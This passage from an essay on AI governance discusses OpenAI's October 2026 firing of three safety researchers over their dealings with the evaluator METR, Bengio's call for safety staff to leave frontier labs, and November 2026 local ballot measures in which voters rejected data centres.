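On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected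 to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, the non-profit that tests new models, although talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders cannot tell what happened here without seeing the messages and knowing how OpenAI treated similar breaches. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Staff who are unsure what they are allowed to say may keep quiet, even if the company did not intend that.

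The case matters for Amodei's plan, whose first step OpenAI had promised to adopt less than a month earlier. Evaluators with badges and laptops can read many documents, but they depend on employees to tell them which ones are important. If employees can lose their jobs over how they talk to evaluators, the companies need to publish clear rules about what staff may say, and someone other than the employer should settle disputes.

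Bengio had gone further the day before the announcement, in an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). There is a good case for his advice, because respected safety researchers lend a company credibility and can speak more freely after they leave. Some of them could work at LawZero, the organisation Bengio had started to build safer AI.

But employees who leave can no longer fix a dangerous training run or notice that somebody has skipped a test. If the most worried employees resign, a later survey of staff will also find less worry, and outsiders could mistake that for evidence that the danger has shrunk. Coxon said Anthropic's staff believed they had to build the technology because nobody else would act responsibly, but staff at every rival company can reason the same way. Leaving helps most if many employees go at once, or if those who go take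 their evidence to a regulator that can act on it.

### Votes on data centres

Eight weeks after Coxon's post, some Americans were able to vote on one AI issue, data centres. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures, most of them restrictions on building, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). They sided against the data centres almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

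Any registered voter living in the area could vote on the ballot measures, whether or not they were an expert, a celebrity or a friend of the organisers. The results carried legal weight that the open letters and citizens' panels lacked. Fiorino had compared such measures with other methods in 1990. In a ballot measure, voters decide directly, though usually only between yes and no.

Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Residents know a good deal about these issues and could form a view without accepting anyone's forecast about superintelligence. An Associated Press poll in September had found about 60 percent support for limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties. In the week of the Pro-Human Assembly, while Johnson was refusing a moratorium on AI, the House had scheduled a vote on a bill to protect households from higher energy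 costs caused by data centres.

The near-unanimous result overstates national opposition, because measures reach the ballot mainly where people already object to a project. It supports McCoy's prediction that everyday worries get people involved, but it also gives some support to Leicht's fear, since voters were not asked about extinction or about who controls AI. If one town refuses a data centre, it may be built in another. If enough towns refuse, building slows and computing power becomes more expensive. That could slow AI development as a side effect, but companies would still decide what to train on the computers they have.
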